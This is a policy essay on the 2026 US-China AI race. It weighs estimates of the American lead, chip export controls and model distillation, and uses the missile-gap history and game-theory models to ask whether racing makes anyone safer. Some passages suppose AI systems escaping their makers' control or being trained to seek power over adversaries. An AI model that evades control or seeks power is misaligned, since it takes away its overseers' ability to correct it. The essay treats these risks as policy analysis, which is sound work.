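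### Why estimates of the lead disagree

Several people with different access to information have estimated the US lead over China in 2026. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, used public benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, and the best of these are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group, looked only at cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, gave a figure at a conference in July, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reports an estimate Demis Hassabis gave at Davos, and Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

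| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2026, in eWeek | Chinese and American companies | About 6 months |
| Chhabra, July 2026, in Seth | An average across models | 6 to 9 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models and the leading ones, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Wang, November 2026, in Freedom Frequency | Leading laboratories in each country | 6 to 9 months |
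| Amodei, November 2026 | American frontier companies and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | The best open-weight Chinese model and the best public closed models | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's goal for 2028 | American and Chinese models | 12 to 24 months |

Most of these estimates cluster around six to nine months. Raschka's three months is the outlier, partly because he compares only models the public can use, and American companies hold some of theirs back. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, and in November it paused general releases of new frontier models. While that pause lasts, the gap between public models can close without any progress in China. A legislator who hears in the spring that China has caught up should ask whether the comparison includes models that American companies have built but not released.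 Anthropic believes Chinese laboratories now keep their best models private too, so a comparison of public models may also miss those.

The gap also depends on the skill being tested. Open-weight models were about three months behind on general benchmarks but six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, though the two estimates were made two months apart and used different methods. The cybersecurity figure is more useful for national security, because a government would want to use AI to break into computers.

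Even a perfect measurement of the gap in months can mislead, because analysts usually measure how long ago an American model could do what the best Chinese model does today. A government deciding how long it can safely wait needs to know how long China will take to match today's best American model. The two figures are equal only if both countries advance at the same speed. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory's extra chips might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart with equally capable AI. At that ratio, the Chinese laboratory would take about eleven months to make six months of American progress if it worked unaided.

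When AI progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. If the whole American frontier has sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, a six-month lag now represents as large a gap as a one-year lag did before. The lag could even shrink in months while the American advantage in ability grows.

China may also close the gap overnight by copying American models or stealing their weights. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can do this, and notes that frontier developers are not on track to secure their systems against a state. Every estimate in the table describes how long China would need without a successful theft.

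Amodei wrote in September that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so a company can make the same safety programme look prudent or reckless by choosing its estimate of that lead. Amodei's own range is wide enough to allow either. Anthropic's goal of a 12 to 24 month lead would remove much of the pressure not to slow down, but that is roughly twice the present lead or more. The company expects to reach it only if governments close the two routes by which it says Chinese laboratories keep up.

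### The chip gap and the leaks in it

America's lead over China is much larger in chips than in models, and analysts agree more closely on its size. Wang puts American computing power for AI at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack puts it at about nine times. A study cited by Anthropic projects 11 times if Washington tightens its controls. China is even further behind in producing its own chips. An analysis of company plans, also cited by Anthropic, projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These percentages show a wider gap than the estimates of total computing power because they leave out the American chips that Chinese companies already own, smuggle in or rent abroad.

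The gap in computing power is smaller between individual companies than between the two countries. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. This figure is a better guide to who will build AGI first than the national total, at least while the several American companies don't pool their chips.

China can't quickly close the gap by building more factories. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints tiny patterns on silicon with machines that only the Dutch company ASML has managed to make. American and allied export controls keep those machines out of China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC gets fewer usable chips from each batch than the market leader, Taiwan's TSMC, and those chips perform worse. AI Futures Project's *why america wins* predicts that catching up will take many years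 and that China will still rely partly on smuggling in 2027 and 2028.

Export controls seem to be limiting Chinese laboratories' supply of chips, as intended. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say chip shortages are one of their main constraints, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge". These statements are more credible than those of American companies that want the controls, because a Chinese executive gains nothing at home by admitting dependence. However, an executive who hoped to persuade Washington to sell more chips might exaggerate the need.

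The export controls also have gaps. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, according to the Financial Times. This is legal because American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. Still, in Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

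If chips matter this much, a seven- to ninefold advantage ought to produce a lead of more than six to nine months. Smuggled and rented chips only partly explain why the lead is so small, since estimates of China's total should already count many of them. A follower also needs less compute than a leader because it knows which approaches work and can skip the failures. And Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic and Parrack both expect chips to matter more as AI does more of the research, because a company can then use them to run more AI researchers. If they are right, the American lead should start to grow during 2027, provided the controls hold. If it doesn't grow, the argument that chip controls will secure a long lead becomes much weaker.

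### How much distillation explains

Anthropic's other explanation is that Chinese laboratories copy American models through distillation. Chhabra said at the July conference that virtually all of China's leading laboratories were distilling American models, and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped them do it. He said the United States could be 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation. By his estimates, distillation has cut the American lead in half.

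An American official similarly told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But in the same article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in talks that July as a standard technique. It is indeed common, and American companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Anthropic objects to competitors using fraudulent accounts to copy models, and it cites a state-owned Chinese outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on.

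Nobody outside the companies can verify Chhabra's figure. Closed accounts show that people are trying to copy the models, but not how much they learn, and nobody has observed the situation without distillation for which he estimates the lead. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of holding its beliefs about China like a religion and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. That is unfair, given how many sources *2028* cites, but readers do have to take Anthropic's word for the distillation figure. Anthropic could respond by letting independent evaluators examine its account data and test how much a model gains from a known quantity of Claude's answers.

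The dispute matters because it affects whether China could reach AGI first. A laboratory that mainly copies can stay close behind, but copying alone will not take it past the model it copies, so China would be very unlikely to reach AGI first if it depended on distillation. A laboratory with good methods of its own might overtake, especially if it got more chips. Anthropic says both that Chinese laboratories rely on harvesting American models and that they might overtake the frontier without new controls. These claims are consistent, because Anthropic also fears that China will get more chips. But the more of China's progress it attributes to copying, the harder it is to argue that American companies must hurry to avoid coming second.

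We will soon be able to test how much distillation matters. If Congress bans it and the companies get better at blocking it, the lead over China should widen by roughly the six to nine months that Chhabra's figures imply, within about a year. If the lead hardly changes, distillation was the smaller factor.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The United States has misjudged a rival's technology before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. A month later the Gaither committee, a group of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that America could soon be vulnerable to Soviet missiles and proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years. In August 1958 a National Intelligence Estimate projected that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles sometime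 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Senator John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his presidential campaign.

The gap was in America's favour. Satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the true number was about four. The Soviet Union had tested a missile too clumsy to deploy in large numbers, so it decided to wait for a better one.

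The estimate of 500 missiles described what Soviet industry could build if its leaders chose to, but politicians and newspapers repeated it as if it were a plan. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, gave the highest estimates. Eisenhower had U-2 spy plane photographs that showed no large deployment, but their coverage was patchy and he wouldn't reveal how he got them.

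Kennedy accelerated the American missile programme in 1961, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and more than 600 other missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said that year that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, though he still defended the decision given what officials knew at the time. The false alarm was not the only cause of the buildup, since Congress and the Air Force pressed for more missiles even after it had ended. The false alarm also added to the danger. In October 1961 the administration publicly described America's real superiority, and historians count the imbalance among Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba a year later.

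Much the same could happen with AI. The case for hurrying depends on what China has decided to do, and its talent, money and factories show only what it could attempt. Laboratories and investors stand to gain from high estimates of Chinese progress, as the Air Force did from high estimates of Soviet missiles, and Chinese companies seeking customers may boast as Khrushchev did. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress, and warns that leaders who falsely believe they are in an arms race may take risks that make catastrophe more likely.

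The comparison isn't exact, because anyone can test a released Chinese model, whereas nobody in 1958 could inspect a Soviet missile. But Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. Governments also underestimate their rivals. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. A legislator who receives an alarming estimate should therefore ask whether it describes a capability or a decision, what physical evidence supports it, and which agency dissented.

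### What would show a sprint

Analysts can test China's decisions the same way as company decisions, by looking for choices that a country sprinting to AGI would make differently from one that wants economic growth, a modern army and its own chips. Most of what China does now would make sense for either kind of country.

The clearest sign that China is racing would be pooling computing power. If Beijing took chips from several companies and gave them to one project, that project could have much more computing power than any single Chinese laboratory has today, while American computing power stayed divided among competing companies. Those chips could no longer serve customers or support the AI+ plan, and a government would be unlikely to accept that for a goal it considered remote. Pooling would also be difficult to hide completely. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests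 monitoring the electricity that data centres draw from the grid, tracking chip smuggling, and keeping lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. Dozens of those researchers stopping publication within a few months would be much more worrying than another speech about leadership in AI.

Some other changes would be weaker evidence that China is racing to AGI than they seem. Chinese laboratories may stop giving away their best models to earn more money, as OpenAI did years ago. More military contracts would show that the army wants useful AI, but not necessarily AGI. Weak safety testing isn't good evidence of haste either. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year, but companies with small budgets and little regulation might neglect testing even if they weren't trying to build AGI.

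Evidence against a sprint would include Chinese laboratories still releasing models close to their best and Beijing still putting scarce chips into ordinary uses. Its treatment of foreign chips is especially useful evidence, because a state in a hurry would take every good chip it could get. In 2025, however, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed them. The most likely reason is that Beijing wanted to build up its own chipmakers and was willing to lose some time in AI to do it. If it now rushed to buy every American chip it could, even if that hurt its own chipmakers, that would suggest its priorities had changed.

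If China agreed to let foreign inspectors count the chips at its largest data centres, that would be the strongest evidence against a sprint, since a government with a secret project would have the most to lose from an inspection. The incident hotline that Washington and Beijing have agreed on is a much smaller step. Outsiders will begin to learn something about Chinese intentions from it if Beijing uses it to report an accident that nobody else had noticed.

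## How to work out whether going faster makes anyone safer

Most estimates put the American lead over China at six to nine months, but a lead makes people safer only if someone uses the time. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei explained why he still wanted one. If the two countries are neck and neck, he said, "there will be basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing on, because each has to worry that the other's AI is unsafe and that the other will use it to dominate. He argued that a country two years ahead could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front.

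This works only if the leader uses part of the lead for safety work. A country that uses the whole two years to get further ahead ends up with stronger AI that it understands no better. Even if a lead is worth having, it doesn't follow that a country should get one by going faster.

### Where the extra time comes from

Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding back its adversary, and he admitted that the more it accelerates, the less time it has to be careful. Suppose, for example, that American developers are 24 months away from AI that could do catastrophic damage, and Chinese developers are 30 months away. The Americans can stop just short of that point and work on safety for six months without being overtaken.

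Now suppose they speed up and get there in 18 months. They then have 12 months to spend on safety instead of six. But they still have to move on by month 30, because China's progress sets that date, so speeding up hasn't delayed dangerous AI. It has only given the Americans six more months with nearly dangerous models and six fewer months before those models arrive.

That exchange could still be worth making. In September, Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If researchers can learn that much more from stronger models, that is a reason to build them quickly and then stop.

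Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a reason to doubt that going faster makes anyone safer. If development runs twice as fast, each generation of models is in use for half as long, so researchers learn less from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which have little value to a developer that can't stop when a model fails them. A plan to hurry and then stop therefore makes sense only if the developer is sure it will be able to stop.

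The plan gets much worse if American acceleration speeds up China too. Chinese developers read American papers, distil American models and may steal some. Suppose this brings the Chinese date forward from month 30 to month 26. The Americans, arriving at month 18, would have eight months before China catches up, instead of the original six. They could truthfully say their lead had grown, but everyone would have four months less before dangerous AI arrives. That includes legislatures and treaty negotiators, who can't work faster just because AI models do.

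Slowing the rival down has the opposite effect. If chip controls delay Chinese AGI from month 30 to month 36, the Americans gain six months without building anything sooner. So among the policies that companies defend by pointing to the lead, the case for making people safer is strongest for chip controls and protection against theft and weakest for faster American development.

The value of a longer lead depends on how long the safety work takes. If the work takes less time than the present lead provides, American developers already have enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and if so, no forecast lead is long enough. A longer lead matters only if the time needed falls between these two cases. Amodei seems to think it does, since he wrote in September that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.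 Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months depends on an estimate close to his, which nobody has shown to be right.

A two-year lead would take pressure off American developers, but it could put Beijing under great pressure. A government that expects AGI to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to sabotage the rival's data centres, or even start a war, before that happens. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a sudden shift in power could make states quick to shoot in a crisis even if the fear were groundless. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

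Being first may also be a less decisive advantage than either government expects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country one step ahead in capability could dominate its rival. It might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and theft makes a lead that large hard to keep. If they are right, it matters less whether a country wins or comes a close second.

### Two contests at once

The United States has several AI companies, and by Amodei's own figures they are rarely more than a few months apart. When he talks of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, he treats them as one developer. Suppose the best American company is two months ahead of the next and eight months ahead of China. Acting alone, it can spend only two of those eight months on extra safety work before a domestic rival overtakes it.

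Amodei proposes to solve this with a law. He told ChinaTalk that American companies can all be made to follow the same rules, so that each knows the others are taking the same precautions, whereas the United States and China are in "Hobbesian international anarchy". This is the strongest part of his position, and it makes the national lead an argument for such a law. If every American developer must wait, all eight months of the lead become available for precautions. A government that rejects the law because of China therefore gives up the main benefit that was supposed to justify the lead.

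Companies could try to agree among themselves instead. In July, when employees of the frontier developers called for pacing, Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought no company could credibly slow down alone. The companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and apply to everyone at the same time. Competitors who agree to slow development may break antitrust law, and some companies have asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request "a ruse". Their suspicion is healthy, because the largest companies could use private talks about safety to protect their position. But if Congress sets one waiting period for every company, they don't need an agreement, and this problem mostly disappears.

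A government could go further and merge the leading efforts into one project. That project could use the country's entire lead over its rivals, pool the country's chips, and assign all its security staff to protecting one set of models. Judged only by the time it makes available, a single well-secured project is better than several companies racing each other.

But a single national project has serious drawbacks. Researchers who think a company is reckless can now leave for a competitor, and Amodei's Race to the Top depends on this. With one project, they would have no competitor to join, and a mistaken belief about alignment could go unchallenged because nobody else is building at the frontier. Whoever runs the project would hold the unchecked power that OpenAI's founders feared in 2015. Starting a national AGI project would also be about the strongest signal Washington could send Beijing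 that it should start one too.

Several companies under one law would keep most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks, if the law covers security and waiting periods and outside evaluators can check compliance. The argument for a lead can't support the present arrangement, in which several companies compete at full speed and most of the national lead goes unused. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is a small exception.

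### When racing is the rational choice

Many people think a race with China is inevitable because holding back is too risky for either side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this reasoning as a game in which two countries, A and B, each choose to race or hold back. The numbers rank the outcomes for each country, with higher numbers being better, so a 4 is better than a 2 but not necessarily twice as good.

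| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Country A can choose without knowing what B will do. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and appeals to good sense won't change the outcome, since each side is already acting sensibly.

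Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong and change them in stages. They first cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because hurried development makes accidents, misuse and war more likely. This changes nobody's best choice, since 1 is still better than the 0 from holding back while the other side races. Next they cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They say racing is then no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. If B holds back, A now does equally well either way, but if B races, A still does better by racing, so a government worried that its rival will race would race too.

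Their last change, which affects the result most, is to raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could share safety research and would be less likely to fight. Now A should hold back if B does (5 against 3) and race if B does (1 against 0). This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to go off after hares alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the players reach depends on trust. If the numbers are taken literally, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that B will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, but the calculation shows that restraint need not require much trust.

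A mutual race is not the worst outcome for a country in any of their versions. They say in a footnote that it might be, because human extinction could be much worse than a rival's decisive advantage, but they set the point aside, and it deserves more attention. If we change only the value of a mutual race in the original table, from 2 to −1, A still does best by racing when B holds back. But if B races, A should now hold back, because 0 is better than −1. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

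In a game of chicken, "China is racing, so we must race" is bad advice, because the best response to a rival who is certain to race is to stop. So if A can convince B that it will race whatever happens, B's best reply is to give way. This makes talk of winning no matter what a sensible tactic, but both sides can use it, and if both mean it, they get the worst outcome in the game.

Which game the two countries are playing depends on how they answer two questions.

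| | A mutual race is better than letting the rival race alone | A mutual race is worse than letting the rival race alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone is better than mutual restraint | Race, whatever the rival does | Do the opposite of what the rival does |
| Mutual restraint is better than racing alone | Do the same as the rival | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

People who say the logic of the race is inescapable assume the top left answer. It may be correct, but they need to argue for both halves of it.

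The hardest part is judging how much danger the second racer adds. If China were racing recklessly, the United States would be exposed to a Chinese accident whether it raced or not, and joining in might make things only slightly worse. Because of this objection, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do against a rival that is certain to race. But they argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do so.

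The record only partly supports that reply. Washington restricted chip sales in 2022 and declared a race in 2025, yet the evidence still doesn't show the Chinese state racing to build AGI. American racing therefore hasn't so far had the feared effect of pushing China to race. But this also means it isn't clear that a rival is already racing, which is the condition that would make racing rational.

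### Trading safety for speed

Developers don't usually choose between racing and holding back altogether. They decide whether to run another month of tests. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model of that choice in *Racing to the precipice*, published in the journal AI & Society in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the winner's AI settles the future for everyone. The model has four main ingredients:

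- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill counts for more in the race, and a small one means that cutting corners does.
- Safety, *s*, is how much care a team takes, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI, if it wins, causes no disaster.
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because care slows it down. The team with the highest score wins.
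- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing, also from 0 to 1. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. At zero enmity it doesn't care who wins. At full enmity it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader chooses a level of safety, *s*. The follower can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth about *s* − *d* to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore gains by overtaking when *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. This means the leader can't raise *s* above *d*/*e* without the follower undercutting it. The risk of disaster is then 1 − *d*/*e*, or zero if *d* is at least as large as *e*.

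Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.2. If enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the risk falls to 60%. If it is 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and the risk is zero.

The formula supports Amodei's claim that a lead improves safety, because a larger *d* lets the leader take more care. But halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. A policy that lengthens the American lead by 50% but doubles the enmity therefore puts everyone in more danger.

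The model also applies to competition between American companies. The gap between them is small, which is bad for safety. But a company that mainly wants democracies to reach AGI first should have very little enmity towards another American company, because it would get most of what it wants even if it lost. If the companies believed what they tell governments and trusted each other to be careful, the small gap would hardly matter. If they cut corners to stay ahead of each other, they must have some other reason, such as money or a belief that their competitors are reckless.

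Adding teams usually raises the risk. In the simplest case to calculate, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose one half and the risk is 50%, while four teams each choose one quarter and the risk rises to 75%. Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams and extra enmity are most dangerous when cutting corners matters more than skill.

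The most surprising result is that information can increase the risk. When the same two teams at full enmity know exactly how far ahead or behind they are, the average risk rises from 50% to about 67%. Teams that can see they are almost level know that a small sacrifice of safety will decide the contest, so they have more reason to make it than teams that can't see this.

The model doesn't show that secrecy is good policy, because its teams can't make or check promises and can use information only to decide whether to undercut each other. An evaluator's confirmation that a competitor has finished its safety tests is a different kind of information from a benchmark that shows the competitor two weeks behind. Companies publish plenty of benchmark scores, but outside confirmation of safety work is much rarer.

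The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also assumes that skill and carelessness are the only ways to win, so it can't represent a country that gets ahead by buying more chips. It further assumes that no team regards its rival's victory as worse than a disaster. Someone who thinks lasting tyranny would be worse than extinction would take even less care than the model's most hostile team.

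### Strategies other than racing

Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the entente would turn competition with China into a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he thinks everyone loses if anyone builds AGI before learning how to control it. He expects AGI to arrive before a way to control it does. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and rejects the excuse that a company must keep such a plan secret, because a company that lost the race would much rather its competitor used the plan than lost control of AGI.

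He would have each country permit what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable AI built for particular jobs, and hold back AGI until its developers can give numerical guarantees of safety. Regulators already require such figures for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He thinks no treaty is needed at first, because the United States and China would each adopt these standards to protect itself, as both did with medicines and aircraft. They could harmonise their rules later and then press other countries to follow.

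Tegmark's proposal is attractive because no country has to trust a rival. But a country that holds back from AGI alone is still exposed to AGI built elsewhere, whereas an unsafe aircraft mostly harms the country that flies it. If Beijing thought AGI could be controlled, self-interest might not lead it to adopt Tegmark's rules. Tool AI has also become harder to define since 2024, because companies now sell models that work on their own for days and use them to build better ones. And Tegmark overstates the threat when he writes that the entente "virtually guarantees that China will too" race, since there is still little sign that the Chinese state is sprinting to AGI.

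In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against the race using its supporters' own assumptions. Supporters want to race because they think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. But if that is true and governments know it, a rival has an overwhelming reason to prevent the leader from finishing, by war if necessary. The leader would also be building something powerful enough to overthrow its makers. Even if the leader kept control, whoever commanded the system could use it against democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better to cooperate if each could trust the other to do the same.

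The argument is hard to rebut by doubting the power of superintelligence, because that doubt also removes the reason to race. But it can persuade only governments that accept its premises. A government might believe superintelligence would give it an advantage but dismiss the danger of losing control, as Trump's remarks suggest he does. A government can also see that cooperation would be best and still race because it can't check what the other side is doing.

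In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that countries rely on threats instead of trust. They call the plan mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks, and only as a last resort by bombing the data centres. Each country would know this, so none would try. The paper argues that this would be cheaper and more reliable for a frightened state than racing to build superintelligence itself.

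Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could gain time but list several ways it could fail. As companies strengthen their defences, perhaps using AI, sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working. That would leave only missiles, which a government might fire at the wrong data centre after mistaking an ordinary training run for a forbidden one. Deterrence also requires both sides to believe in it beforehand, because a country that doesn't know its project will provoke an attack won't be deterred. Better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips a project needs, so eventually there may be no large target to hit. The threats could also make AI itself more dangerous, if countries train their systems to seek power over an adversary.

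They still don't reject the idea, because a race might carry as much risk of nuclear war. Whether or not a government adopts the proposal, it raises a problem for a company that argues for a wide lead, because the closer the United States came to a decisive advantage, the more reason China would have to attack the data centres meant to provide it.

The AI Futures Project's plan, as Lifland explains it, is for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing, and use other means to slow China down.

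Amodei reverses the order. He wants American developers to slow down while keeping their lead, and democratic governments to negotiate from that position. The disagreement comes mainly from how long each thinks it will take to make AI safe. Someone who expects it to take a year or two can hope to fit that work within a growing national lead, but someone who expects it to take many years needs an agreement with China, however large the lead becomes.

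The American lead would shrink during a pause while diplomats talked. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, which is longer than any current estimate of that lead. China could stall, and people in Washington would disagree about when the talks had failed. A pause would therefore need a deadline, or a condition for ending it that both sides understood in advance.

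But the lead might shrink more slowly than this suggests. *America First*, a newsletter article, questions whether the United States needs China's agreement to pause, since the case for global coordination assumes that China would otherwise overtake it. If Chinese laboratories depend on distilling American models as heavily as Anthropic says, they would slow down when those models stopped improving, but a long pause would be risky if they depend on them much less.

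Countries would also have to verify and enforce any agreement. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors can find them, but an inspection might reveal commercial or military secrets, and algorithms that need fewer chips make cheating easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that, beyond severe economic sanctions, there are few concrete proposals for punishing a country that breaks an agreement. In 2025 Amodei expected treaties to make things perhaps 10% safer and said that only compelling evidence of danger to every country would achieve much more. He told people who wanted a pause that their main task was to produce that evidence. The following year he cited the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons to slow down, and made coordination with China a step in his plan.

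### Whether hostile language makes agreement harder

Several of these strategies depend on persuading Beijing that American restraint is sincere, but the companies describe Beijing as a threat to the free world. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci says it is unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He cites a study that found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more reluctant to cooperate with them against a common threat.

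That is thin evidence, because Falcucci doesn't name the study and acknowledges that it measured public attitudes, not the decisions of political leaders. If the finding is right, it matters most in the United States, where voters who have heard for two years that China wants to dominate the world may punish a president who signs an agreement with it. Falcucci also makes this point in his letter, where he worries that the language will put extra pressure on democratic governments even if Amodei's assessment of China is accurate.

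Hostile governments have made agreements before. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it four years later that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had a new leader by then, so the insult may have delayed the agreement or made no difference. Beijing denounced Amodei's September essay as a bid for technological hegemony. That month, the White House hosted a Chinese state visit and announced the hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei applauded. Harsh language evidently didn't rule out a small practical measure. But a hotline doesn't require either side to give up any AI capability, so it is a poor guide to whether they could agree on a slowdown.

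The terms each side can offer may matter more than how they talk. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage, but the history of arms control gives some reason to expect the opposite. The Soviet Union entered the 1969 talks when it had roughly caught up in land-based missiles and a freeze no longer meant accepting permanent inferiority. If Washington proposed a slowdown while it was two years ahead and kept its chip controls, China would have to agree to stay behind. American negotiators would have to offer something large in return, such as access to chips under inspection, and that would give up part of the lead Anthropic wants to negotiate from.

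## How to weigh an authoritarian lead against losing control of AI

Amodei fears that a Chinese lead in AI would end in tyranny. Many of his critics fear that rushing to prevent this would cause an irreversible disaster. The companies rarely compare the two harms, and Zuckerberg gave no argument when he did. Arithmetic can show how bad an authoritarian lead would have to be to justify a given amount of extra danger, but not how bad either outcome would actually be.

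### The break-even point

Set the harm of an AI catastrophe at 1, and let *k* be the harm of authoritarian dominance on the same scale. If *k* is 0.5, dominance is half as bad as the catastrophe, and if *k* is 2 it is twice as bad. Compared with a slower pace, racing adds some chance of catastrophe and removes some chance of dominance. On expected harm alone, racing is justified only if

*k* > added chance of catastrophe ÷ reduction in the chance of authoritarian dominance

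Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 7% to 10% and cuts the chance of authoritarian dominance from 15% to 5%. Because it adds three percentage points of one risk and removes ten of the other, racing is the better choice only if dominance would be more than 30% as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who thinks it would be half as bad should then favour racing. But if racing cuts the chance of dominance only from 15% to 13%, dominance would have to be more than 1.5 times as bad as the catastrophe to justify it.

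The case for racing depends on how much racing changes each risk. Someone who starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe and someone who starts from 5% will get the same answer if they agree on how much racing adds to the risk. The percentages that AI executives quote therefore don't settle whether to race. Amodei insists that building AI isn't like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, a company that wants to justify hurrying has to estimate how much its own hurry changes the odds.

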